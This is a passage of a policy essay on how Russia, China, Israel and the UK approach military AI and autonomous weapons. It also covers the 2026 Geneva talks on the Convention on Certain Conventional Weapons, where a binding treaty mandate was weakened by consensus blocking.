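Russia also has a new command system called Svod. It combines information from drones, other sensors and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units, according to *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares. Analysts infer that Russia introduced it partly because its officers could not make decisions in time during individual engagements. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI, considers Svod less centralised than the networks with which the US and other Western countries have tried to connect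 all their forces.

This does not fully fit the usual view of the Russian army as rigid. Svod's shared map might help a captain act without waiting for a general, or let the general watch the captain more closely. The effect depends on who has the authority to open fire, which the map does not change.

### China

The Chinese army belongs to the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands it. Political officers share authority with unit commanders. At the UN talks in 2018, China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its later proposals describe an unacceptable weapon as one that kills, operates without any human involvement, strikes indiscriminately, evolves beyond what people expect, and cannot be switched off. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a drone that can be switched off would be acceptable.

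China bought Israel's radar-hunting Harpy in the 1990s and later displayed a similar drone of its own. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat record from which to judge how its commanders would use newer autonomous weapons. Steckler mentions reports that China trains soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, which suggests China takes the vulnerabilities of military AI seriously.

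Analysts often infer that China wants to automate military decisions from Chinese military writing about "intelligentised" warfare and from the army's own complaints that some of its officers cannot assess a situation or decide what to do. This evidence is of little help in predicting how soon China will use autonomous weapons, because it supports opposite predictions. Software might appeal to leaders who distrust their officers, but leaders who insist on control could also refuse to delegate decisions to a machine.

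### Israel and the United Kingdom

Israel does not appear to have published a detailed policy like the American directive. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Israel, Russia and the US as opponents of a binding treaty. Israel has fielded Harpy for decades and reportedly used Lavender to nominate targets in Gaza.

War also changed who could approve Israeli strikes. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. In Ukraine the war mainly sped up the approval of weapons, while in Israel, if this report is right, it lowered the rank needed to approve an attack, a change that required no new technology.

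Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be live supervision or limits set before launch, so a person need not approve each attack. In practice, the policy is about as flexible as the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Royal Navy, like the US Navy, has long used the Phalanx gun.

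*The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) reports that Britain's defence ministry has published detailed guidance on the ethics of military AI but "remarkably little" on the law. This imbalance is odd because the law binds British forces, while the ministry can rewrite its ethical principles whenever it likes. Britain has not had to apply its policy in a war like Ukraine's, so nobody knows how well it would hold up in one.

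### Do armies that delegate adopt autonomy sooner?

Centralised militaries have not clearly adopted autonomous weapons earlier or later than decentralised ones. Three years after the US Navy first installed Phalanx, the far more centralised Soviet Union began fitting some tanks with Drozd, a system that detected incoming missiles by radar and fired at them automatically. Israel, whose army is known for encouraging initiative, developed Harpy, and China bought it within a few years.

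In the current war, Russia's more centralised army seems to have put target-searching drones into regular use before Ukraine's. A lack of skill is unlikely to explain Ukraine's caution, because an analyst told GZERO Media (2025) that Ukraine was still ahead of Russia in military software. Russia may be less worried about killing civilians, which has little to do with how centralised its army is.

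Armies are also hard to classify by their style of command. Observers credited Ukraine's early successes to mission command, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*. But in May 2025 a Ukrainian battalion commander publicly asked to resign, complaining of senseless orders from above. Units in the same army can buy their own drones while generals still plan their attacks.

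Command style might have some effect, but there are too few cases to detect it by comparison. Jamming and the type of target explain the record better, since they have pushed both centralised and decentralised armies towards autonomy.

### The talks in Geneva

The main diplomatic forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines and blinding lasers. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles in 2019, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by 2026.

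Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the convention's review conference in November 2026, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots used the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

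The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over the final two days. It began as a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and it later became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

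The conference gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. The parties will decide whether it should be binding only after it has been drafted. The US had preferred voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that existing law was enough.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who is openly critical of the outcome, thinks supporters of a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. The group did make some progress, since its previous task was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument and it can now draft a whole one. But any country can still veto the draft.

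No treaty specifically requires human control over autonomous weapons, but the existing law of war imposes duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and these duties can limit autonomy indirectly. If a drone cannot recognise surrender, for example, its users may have to keep a person in control or not launch it where soldiers might surrender. Russia is therefore right that existing law applies. But the law does not specify how much control a person must have, or how close to the attack they must exercise it, which is why the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding rule on "meaningful human control".

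Supporters could write a treaty without the countries that oppose it, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the US nor Russia joined those treaties. War can also weaken a ban among the countries that joined it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Ukraine announced it was suspending its participation.
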